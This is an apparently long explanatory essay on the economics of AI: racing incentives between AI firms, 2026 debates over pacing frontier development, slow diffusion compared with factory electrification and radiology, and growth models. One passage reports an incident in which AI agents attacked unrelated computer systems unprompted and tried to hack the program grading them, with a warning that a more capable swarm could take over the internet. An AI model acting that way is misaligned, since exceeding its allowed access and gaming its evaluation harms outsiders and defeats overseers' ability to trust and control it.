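In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology has often enriched the people who controlled it long before it helped anyone else. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by about 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages caught up later because new industries created jobs and because workers won the vote and formed unions. If they are right, better AI won't bring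 widespread prosperity by itself.

Widespread gains don't require generous companies, though. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competition passed most of the rest to consumers through lower prices.

Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to draft a will, and an AI can do it equally well at a cost of $5. A company with no competitors might charge $450, saving the customer $50. With several competitors, the price might fall to $10, saving the customer $490. The lawyer loses $500 in either case. So the fourth step, that companies charge for what AI produces, is true but doesn't rule out abundance. The outcome depends on how much the companies compete, and on whether people who lose work to AI can find other work that pays.

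Commercial interests may matter more for the kind of abundance AI brings. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A company would have a strong incentive to develop a drug for a cancer common in rich countries, but a much weaker one to develop a drug for a parasite that infects people who can't pay.

### A race between two firms

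Self-interest can fail to prevent a disaster even when nobody wants one. Suppose two AI firms must each choose between testing a model thoroughly and racing to release it. The table shows each firm's profit in billions of dollars.

| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is cautious** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A races** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

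If B is cautious, A earns 14 by racing and 10 by being cautious, and if B races, A earns 6 by racing and 2 by being cautious. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and earn 6 although both would have preferred to be cautious and earn 10.

The firms might escape if they expect to compete again and each can see what the other does. Suppose both are cautious until one of them races, and both race ever after. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, a firm can expect to earn 100 in total by staying cautious, but only 68 by racing first. If the chance is 20 per cent, it can expect 12.5 from caution and 15.5 from racing. In general, with *p* as the chance of another round, caution pays when:

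10 ÷ (1 − p) > 14 + 6p ÷ (1 − p)

This is true only if *p* is greater than one half. A firm that believes the first company to build self-improving AI will win permanently expects few further rounds, so it has little reason to wait. Secrecy makes things worse, since a firm can't respond to a rival's recklessness without knowing about it. This is one argument for putting outside evaluators inside the companies.

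A $5 billion fine for racing would also solve the problem, but someone outside the two firms would have to impose it. With the fine, racing would earn $9 billion instead of $14 billion against a cautious rival, and $1 billion instead of $6 billion against a reckless one.

People inside the companies describe their situation in much the same way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, have a reason to present themselves as trapped, because it excuses them for carrying on. Still, Amodei and his fellow executives have more power to slow down than almost anyone, and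 they have said publicly that competition discourages each company from doing so.

Amodei (2026) thinks companies can change the payoffs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and its rivals copy it to keep up. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. In the example above, racing would stop being profitable if a reputation for caution were worth more than $4 billion. But Amodei concedes that leading the field, which makes Anthropic's example more influential, also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz doubts that gaining influence is worth speeding up the field, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

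### How much did companies slow down in 2026?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its other research during the delay. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which it might do even if it hardly postpones dangerous capabilities.

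Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They expect the delays to be this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used a model of AI progress from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

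Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who now offers to slow to 85. Amodei responds to calls for a full stop by arguing that stopping would be infeasible, would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

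Other people have questioned whether Anthropic deserves its reputation for caution. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they may have had different reasons for signing.

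The organisers also cited Anthropic's publicly documented decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. Van Lente's account of promises suggests why such a commitment is easier to drop than a promise of a better model. Investors and customers can punish a company that fails to deliver the model, but few of them lose money when it abandons a commitment to pause.

The government can stop a company more abruptly. Parekh recounts that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

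### Harms to people who aren't customers

Commercial pressure restrains AI companies most when the people who might be hurt are paying customers. It protects outsiders much less, because they have no subscription to cancel. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He is a rival commenting on an OpenAI failure, although he says that similar, milder incidents have happened at his own company, Anthropic.

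Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose each firm in the earlier example is worth $100 billion, and racing gives it a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs the public $10 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $100 billion. The firm can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and it still gains $4 billion by racing. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep the threat of lawsuits, but neither thinks it is enough without regulation.

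## Why does AI spread more slowly than it improves?

AI companies release better models every few months, but a hospital may take years to change how it treats patients. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, builds a theory of AI's effects around this difference. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on what people do with it, not as something like a new species. They still consider it important, and class it with electricity and the internet.

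When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal technology," they mean that today's AI is a tool that people control, that people will stay in control, and that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They also mean that policy should help society absorb surprises, for example by training workers and protecting a free press, rather than take drastic measures against superintelligence. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

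They call this the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said much like 2025. So far that has been about right for the economy, but not for mathematics.

### Four stages, each with its own delays

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Their term "diffusion" includes the changes to organisations, laws and habits that widespread use requires. The table follows Narayanan's slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

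| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
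| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A product can pass its developer's tests and still fail at work. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms, according to the essay passage quoted in *Lab vs. Life*. After such an experience, a hospital has good reason to adopt the next product slowly.

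Laws and institutions can cause longer delays than nervous users do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation holds up the rest. In law, faster work may not help anyone much, because if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many motions, each side has to answer twice as many, and the case may take as long as before.

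The stages also depend on one another, because developers learn from what happens when people use their products. AlphaZero could play millions of games of chess against itself in a few hours, but a self-driving car has to meet real roadworks and cyclists, and a company can't put thousands of cars on the road until a small number have proved safe. Each improvement let the cars drive in more places, where they collected data for the next improvement, and this loop took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow loop in other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect it where AI would need to experiment on people, as in medicine or economic policy, because societies won't and shouldn't let developers run as many of these experiments as they like.

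This argument is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. It also doesn't show how many decades other fields will take. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on history for that, mainly the electrification of factories.

### How factories learned to use electric motors

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned a long steel shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shaft turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. Machines had to stand in rows beside the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

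Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how most owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved little money, because energy made up about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production. If energy was 2 per cent of a factory's costs and the motor saved a quarter of it, total costs fell by 0.5 per cent.

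In the 1890s some factories began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. The larger gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and shut down one department without stopping the others. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, since the roof no longer had to support tons of steel shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

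Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and about 78 per cent in 1929. Productivity followed with a similar delay. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

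The main reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound four-storey mill would have lost money by knocking it down to save on belts. Devine spoke to a man who had worked in a Maine shoe factory that kept its motor-driven line shaft until 1962. Expertise was also scarce. In a 1990 paper quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that architects and engineers had to work out the new designs for many kinds of factory in many places.

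The boom of the 1920s had other causes besides electric motors. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, partly because political changes freed the utilities from regulation by individual towns. Mass immigration from Europe stopped, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to use labour better. The forty-year delay therefore wasn't inherent to electricity, and might have been years shorter if power had been cheaper and wages higher in 1900.

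### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

David used this history to explain the Solow paradox, Robert Solow's observation that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By his estimate, computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through its factories by the start of the century, so it was too early to expect a productivity boom.

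Economists had offered three explanations for the productivity paradox: statisticians were missing the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the change would take a long time. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that a slow transition tends to produce all three effects together. Personal computers could also add work. A business letter that a secretary had once typed now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to fix the printer, and most firms never calculated what this cost them. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, which supported David's argument, but the pickup faded after about a decade. Some economists also doubted that computers had much in common with electric motors.

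Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later gave the name "productivity J-curve" to the early dip in measured productivity and the rise after it. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million worth of goods a year. It takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to reorganise the firm around AI, so output drops to $9 million and productivity appears to fall by 10 per cent. The ten people have made something valuable, a better way of working, but statisticians don't count it as output. The next year all 100 employees work on production and output rises to $12 million. Productivity now seems to have jumped by a third, which is also misleading, because part of the increase is a return on the previous year's work.

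These errors can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated in 2021 that counting such hidden investments in software and computer hardware would have put American total factor productivity 15.9 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017. A dip may also occur with AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that American manufacturers that adopted AI before ChatGPT's release tended to become less productive at first, although many later outgrew similar firms.

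However, a dip is weak evidence that a rise will follow, because the firm's first-year figures would look the same if the ten employees' new system turned out to be useless. David warned that a transition can waste a lot of money on "blind alleys".

### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious to him that within five years AI would read scans better than they could. The forecast seemed reasonable because radiologists work with digital images, hospitals had millions of past scans for training, and neural networks had recently become very good at recognising pictures.

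AI did become good at reading some scans. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent less reading than those who followed the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Most could detect only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist is supposed to notice anything wrong.

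But hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400, up 55 per cent from 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in diagnostic radiology that year, about 1,200. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

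Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. In a Vancouver study, they spent only about 36 per cent of their working time interpreting images. They also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures such as biopsies, teach, and decide which scan a patient needs. If AI halved the time spent on interpretation, 82 radiologists could do the work of 100.

Growing demand can absorb a saving of that size. If the number of scans rose by 5 per cent a year, the hospital would need all 100 radiologists again after about four years. Ageing populations need more scans, and doctors order more when the results come back sooner. Hospitals also didn't end up with fewer radiologists when digital images replaced film.

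Legal responsibility also slows adoption. American rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, and the doctor who signs the report can be sued over it. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. A sensible radiologist will therefore examine every alert, including the false ones, which uses up some of the time AI saves. But the law allows some automation elsewhere. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

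Narayanan draws a more radical lesson from radiology. He doesn't think anyone has identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. But the evidence can be explained without this idea. Each AI tool looks for only a few conditions, which leaves radiologists plenty to do, and liability and rising demand also help keep them employed. Their jobs still aren't guaranteed in 2040. If AI took over most of their tasks and the law let it sign reports, demand would have to grow enormously to keep them all employed.

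Some clinics have started to redesign the work. *The Installation Trap*, a commentator's article, compares RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, with the factories that moved to unit drive. At RadNet, AI reads the image first and radiologists concentrate on the exceptions. In early use, an AI tool for thyroid ultrasound cut scan times by up to 30 per cent. Most centres may have saved much less, but this kind of change would eventually show up in staffing.

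### Hasn't AI already spread faster than earlier technologies?

By some measures, AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that the share of American employees using AI at work had doubled since 2023, and that AI had spread as far in two years as the internet had in about five. A chatbot runs on a computer that the office already has, and anyone who can type can use it, whereas an electric motor needed wiring and often a new building.

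Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a product without changing how they work. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But personal computers were expensive, and people who bought one usually meant to use it. Much of the early use of chatbots was occasional, and even now workers do few of their tasks mainly with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, far faster than Netflix or Facebook. Netflix charged for a subscription, and Facebook was of little use until one's friends joined. ChatGPT also apparently took about another year to gain its second 100 million users.

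They are less convincing when they mention that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI introduced them. In August 2025 OpenAI began to send difficult questions to such a model automatically. Within days, Sam Altman said that the share of free users using one had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. This suggests that usage had been low partly because the menu was badly designed, and not only because people were slow to change their habits.

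*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in businesses, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment", because firms still have to discover where AI is useful and reorganise the surrounding work until the results are dependable. Institutions that help companies adopt AI told the OECD that managers tend to underestimate how much of the business will have to change (*The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*). A law firm in which every lawyer drafts with a chatbot, but which still bills by the hour and has a partner check each line, has adopted AI without reorganising the work around it.

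The comparison with factories may still exaggerate the delay. Factory owners waited because their buildings were expensive and would last for decades. An office procedure is much cheaper to scrap than a mill. New companies have no old procedures to protect and can take customers from firms that are slow to change.

### Could AI install itself?

Unlike the electric motors that factories adopted, an AI might be able to redesign the workplace that adopts it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A sufficiently capable system could learn on the job as a new employee does, adapt to each company and solve the problems that slow its own adoption. If so, the decades that people took to learn to use electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

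AI agents could remove some delays. An agent that understands a bank's forty-year-old software could help replace it, and one that had watched a team for a month might learn much of what its members have never written down. In 2025, though, OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to their businesses, which suggests the models couldn't yet do this alone.

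Even a highly skilled AI would face other delays. It could write a hospital's application to a regulator overnight, but the hospital would still need the regulator's approval. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition among the obstacles that a rapidly improving AI would still face. Competition might weaken some of these barriers. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could pull ahead and force others to follow.

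### Slow doesn't have to mean normal

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they adopt. A technology could take fifty years to spread and still do something that no earlier one did, such as replacing human thought instead of assisting it. In chess, people once argued that a human working with a computer would always beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped.

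This objection is logically sound. The history of the electric motor supports the prediction of slow economic change, but it has no bearing on whether people will stay in control of AI, because motors don't pursue goals. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two as separate arguments and say that a reader can accept one without the other.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities already looks doubtful. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it easily beat professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving to charity isn't against the donor's interests, but it does cost the donor money.

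They have also become more careful about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even then, because many of the limits on AI are external, and better design can't remove them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he now allows that self-improving AI could make the past a bad guide to the future, which is the transformationalists' main point.

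### Clinical trials and the reform of bottlenecks

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research group that will study how quickly AI spreads, what holds it back and how close AI is to improving itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. It also criticises resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

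Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but would next ask whether drug testing could be faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

According to BIO, an American industry group, a successful drug takes about ten years on average to get from its first human trial to approval, and about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI chose better candidates and doubled that share, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, but each would still take about ten years.

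The Covid-19 vaccines showed how much people can shorten the wait between designing a medicine and getting it approved. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it that December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Moderna prepared each stage before the previous one had finished, and the government paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trial needed only a few months to record enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. Governments could copy the funding and the overlapping stages for other diseases, but researchers testing a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease would still have to wait much longer for results, because patients decline over years.

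## How much could AI raise economic growth?

Slow adoption delays the gains from AI. Their eventual size depends on how much of the economy's work AI does and how much it saves on that work. Economists using the same arithmetic have reached estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Some AI researchers expect faster growth than any large economy has ever achieved.

### Adding up the savings

If a task accounts for 1 per cent of an economy's costs and becomes 30 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.3 per cent more with the same resources. Economists estimate the effect of AI on total factor productivity (TFP) by adding up such savings:

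TFP gain ≈ share of the economy exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

Labour's share comes in because AI mainly saves wages, not rent or raw materials. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu put the four numbers at 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 per cent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or roughly $220 billion a year in an economy the size of America's. He thought even this was probably too high, because many of the remaining tasks have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8 per cent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

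| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of that work worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The share of the economy exposed to AI explains more of the gap than any other input, and it is also the input for which Acemoglu's figure has held up least well. He assumed 20 per cent for the whole decade. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates, using data from late 2025, that AI was already affecting 14 per cent of the economy's tasks. That estimate is conservative because it gives half weight to tasks in which AI only assists and excludes tasks in which people seldom use it.

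Acemoglu's 23 per cent estimate of what is worth automating also looks low for language models. It came from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. A company often has to pay for a vision system built for one job, whereas millions of customers share the cost of a language model. But actual use is still lower than either estimate, at about 10 per cent of the occasions on which AI could help, according to Korinek and colleagues. Acemoglu's estimate of a 27 per cent cost saving has held up best, as trials and leading firms suggest savings of roughly 26 to 36 per cent.

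Correcting only the exposure figure in Acemoglu's formula still gives a small gain. If half of the economy's tasks were exposed and his other numbers stayed the same, the gain would be about 1.7 per cent over ten years. A large gain also requires assuming that firms will use AI for much more of the work it can do, or that it will save much more each time.

The formula leaves out new products, and it understates the effect on GDP because firms also buy more equipment when machines become more useful. In one of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, a TFP gain of 3.1 per cent comes with a GDP gain of 8.3 per cent. The formula is also an approximation for small changes. When AI takes over a large part of the economy's work, the effect depends on how essential the remaining work is.

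### Bottlenecks, cost disease and weak links

Suppose each product in an economy takes an hour of desk work and an hour of manual work, and the economy's 100 workers are split equally between the two. AI then does all the desk work at no cost, but nothing can speed up the manual work. If the 50 desk workers take manual jobs, output doubles, but it can't rise further because every product still needs an hour of manual work. If the desk workers can't or won't move, output doesn't rise at all.

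In general, the most that output can be multiplied by is:

1 ÷ (1 − share of working time automated)

If no task can substitute for another, automating 90 per cent of working time allows output to rise tenfold, and automating 99 per cent allows it to rise a hundredfold. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so under the same assumption, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

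In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how rising productivity in some industries pushes up wages and prices in others. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they will find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects schools, nursing homes and hairdressers.

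Baumol's cost disease slows growth because people spend a smaller share of their money on whatever becomes cheap. Suppose half of all spending goes on factory goods and half on care. If productivity rises by 10 per cent a year in factories and not at all in care, the economy grows by 5 per cent a year. Once factory goods are so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, the economy grows by 1 per cent a year, even though factory productivity is still rising by 10 per cent.

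*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Coyle, 2026) cites William Nordhaus's finding that an hour of comfortable reading light required three hours of labour in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation now makes up about 2 per cent of British GDP. The country couldn't function without it, but making electricity even cheaper would add little to growth.

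The proportions of desk work and manual work can sometimes vary. Better plans, for example, may save a builder time on site. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the proportions are fixed. Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5. At that value, free desk work in the example would let output quadruple instead of double, and at 1 or above there would be no limit on output. Published estimates range from below 1 to above it, so forecasters who agree about AI can still differ enormously about its effect.

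Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks with an elasticity below 1 "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) uses American data to estimate how much of past growth came from automating tasks. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 per cent of TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have helped little, because people would still have been doing all the others.

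In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up for at least 50 years if AI continues the historical pattern, but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. They admit that the data behind these dates are shaky. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic".

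*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critic's blog post, says that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The critic expects at least 30 per cent by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. Jones may well be too cautious about the timing, since AI has repeatedly beaten forecasts of its abilities. But faster progress in mathematics and programming doesn't remove the weak links elsewhere. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of such links.

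### How growth models produce an explosion

In ordinary growth models, a shortage of workers limits growth. If a country with a fixed workforce adds 10 per cent more machines, its output rises by only about 3 per cent, because there are fewer people to operate each machine. Each further investment therefore adds less output.

If machines can do all the work, 10 per cent more machines produce 10 per cent more output, and the economy can keep growing just by building them:

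growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Even if machines replaced all workers, growth would be explosive only if the machines were also cheap compared with what they produce. The American economy has about $3.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output, and Korinek and colleagues assume that capital loses 5 per cent of its value a year. If machines replaced everyone but produced no more per dollar of capital than the economy does now, and the country invested a quarter of its output, it would grow by only about 2 per cent a year. If each dollar of capital instead produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 20 per cent.

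Growth keeps accelerating if machines also do the research. Better machines produce more output, which pays for more research, which leads to better machines. In the example, raising yearly output from $1 to $1.40 per dollar of capital would lift growth from 20 to 30 per cent. In some models, such as one that Aghion published with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in 2019, income becomes infinite by a certain date. Suppose the economy takes 16 years to double, then 8, then 4, and so on. The doublings, however many there are, would all happen within 32 years. Nobody expects infinite income, so something missing from the model would have to stop the process.

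New ideas also get harder to find. On the figures Korinek and colleagues use, doubling research resources eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 27 per cent. This slows the feedback between output and research, but it doesn't stop growth from accelerating once machines do all the work.

Researchers usually define explosive growth as 30 per cent a year, which doubles the economy every two to three years. In simulations, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* found that growth could pass 20 per cent when AI had automated only 30 per cent of useful tasks, and reach 30 per cent when it had automated 50 to 70 per cent. A burst of growth can come well before full automation and then run out, so this finding need not contradict Jones and Tonetti. If tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions, automating 30 per cent of them could raise output by at most 43 per cent. An economy growing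 by 20 per cent a year would use up that gain in two years and need further automation to keep growing. Epoch AI assumes more flexible proportions, and accepts that its result depends on this assumption.

Some people doubt that the planet could support such an economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who notes that even ordinary world growth of 3.5 per cent would make the economy about 30 times larger in a century. He says we don't have enough of the resources we now use to produce that much in the same way. He concludes that profound changes would be needed, not that growth must stop. Reading light, for example, became thousands of times cheaper because people stopped burning whale oil.

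### Growth rates that sound small

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, but think that people who predict it have not thought about what it means. They suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. A country would have to grow by 4.7 per cent a year to become twice as rich in that time, and by 16.6 per cent a year to become ten times as rich. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make it a hundred times as rich as it is now.

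By this standard, Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could raise growth to 10–15 per cent a year is a very strong claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 per cent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. China, the fastest-growing large economy of modern times, averaged about 10 per cent a year over its best three decades, while copying technology that richer countries already had.

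Moll and Imas say that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

1. AI automates work quickly and in every part of the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces. Baumol's cost disease would prevent this, as would a taste for services from other people or a shortage of land and materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
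4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively.

These five conditions are more likely to hold together than a list like this suggests, because they aren't independent. AI good enough to automate the whole economy would probably be good at research too. If the conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance, all five would hold only a third of the time. The fifth may also be unnecessary. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 per cent although faster research has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent. (The scenario does assume rapid improvement in AI itself, which might depend on AI doing AI research.) Explosive research matters more for sustaining such growth than for reaching it once.

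In August, Moll and the investor Andrew Ho bet money on Moll's view against the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 per cent above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions, and only humans count as people, even if official statistics come to include AI systems. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which makes the bet fair if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent.

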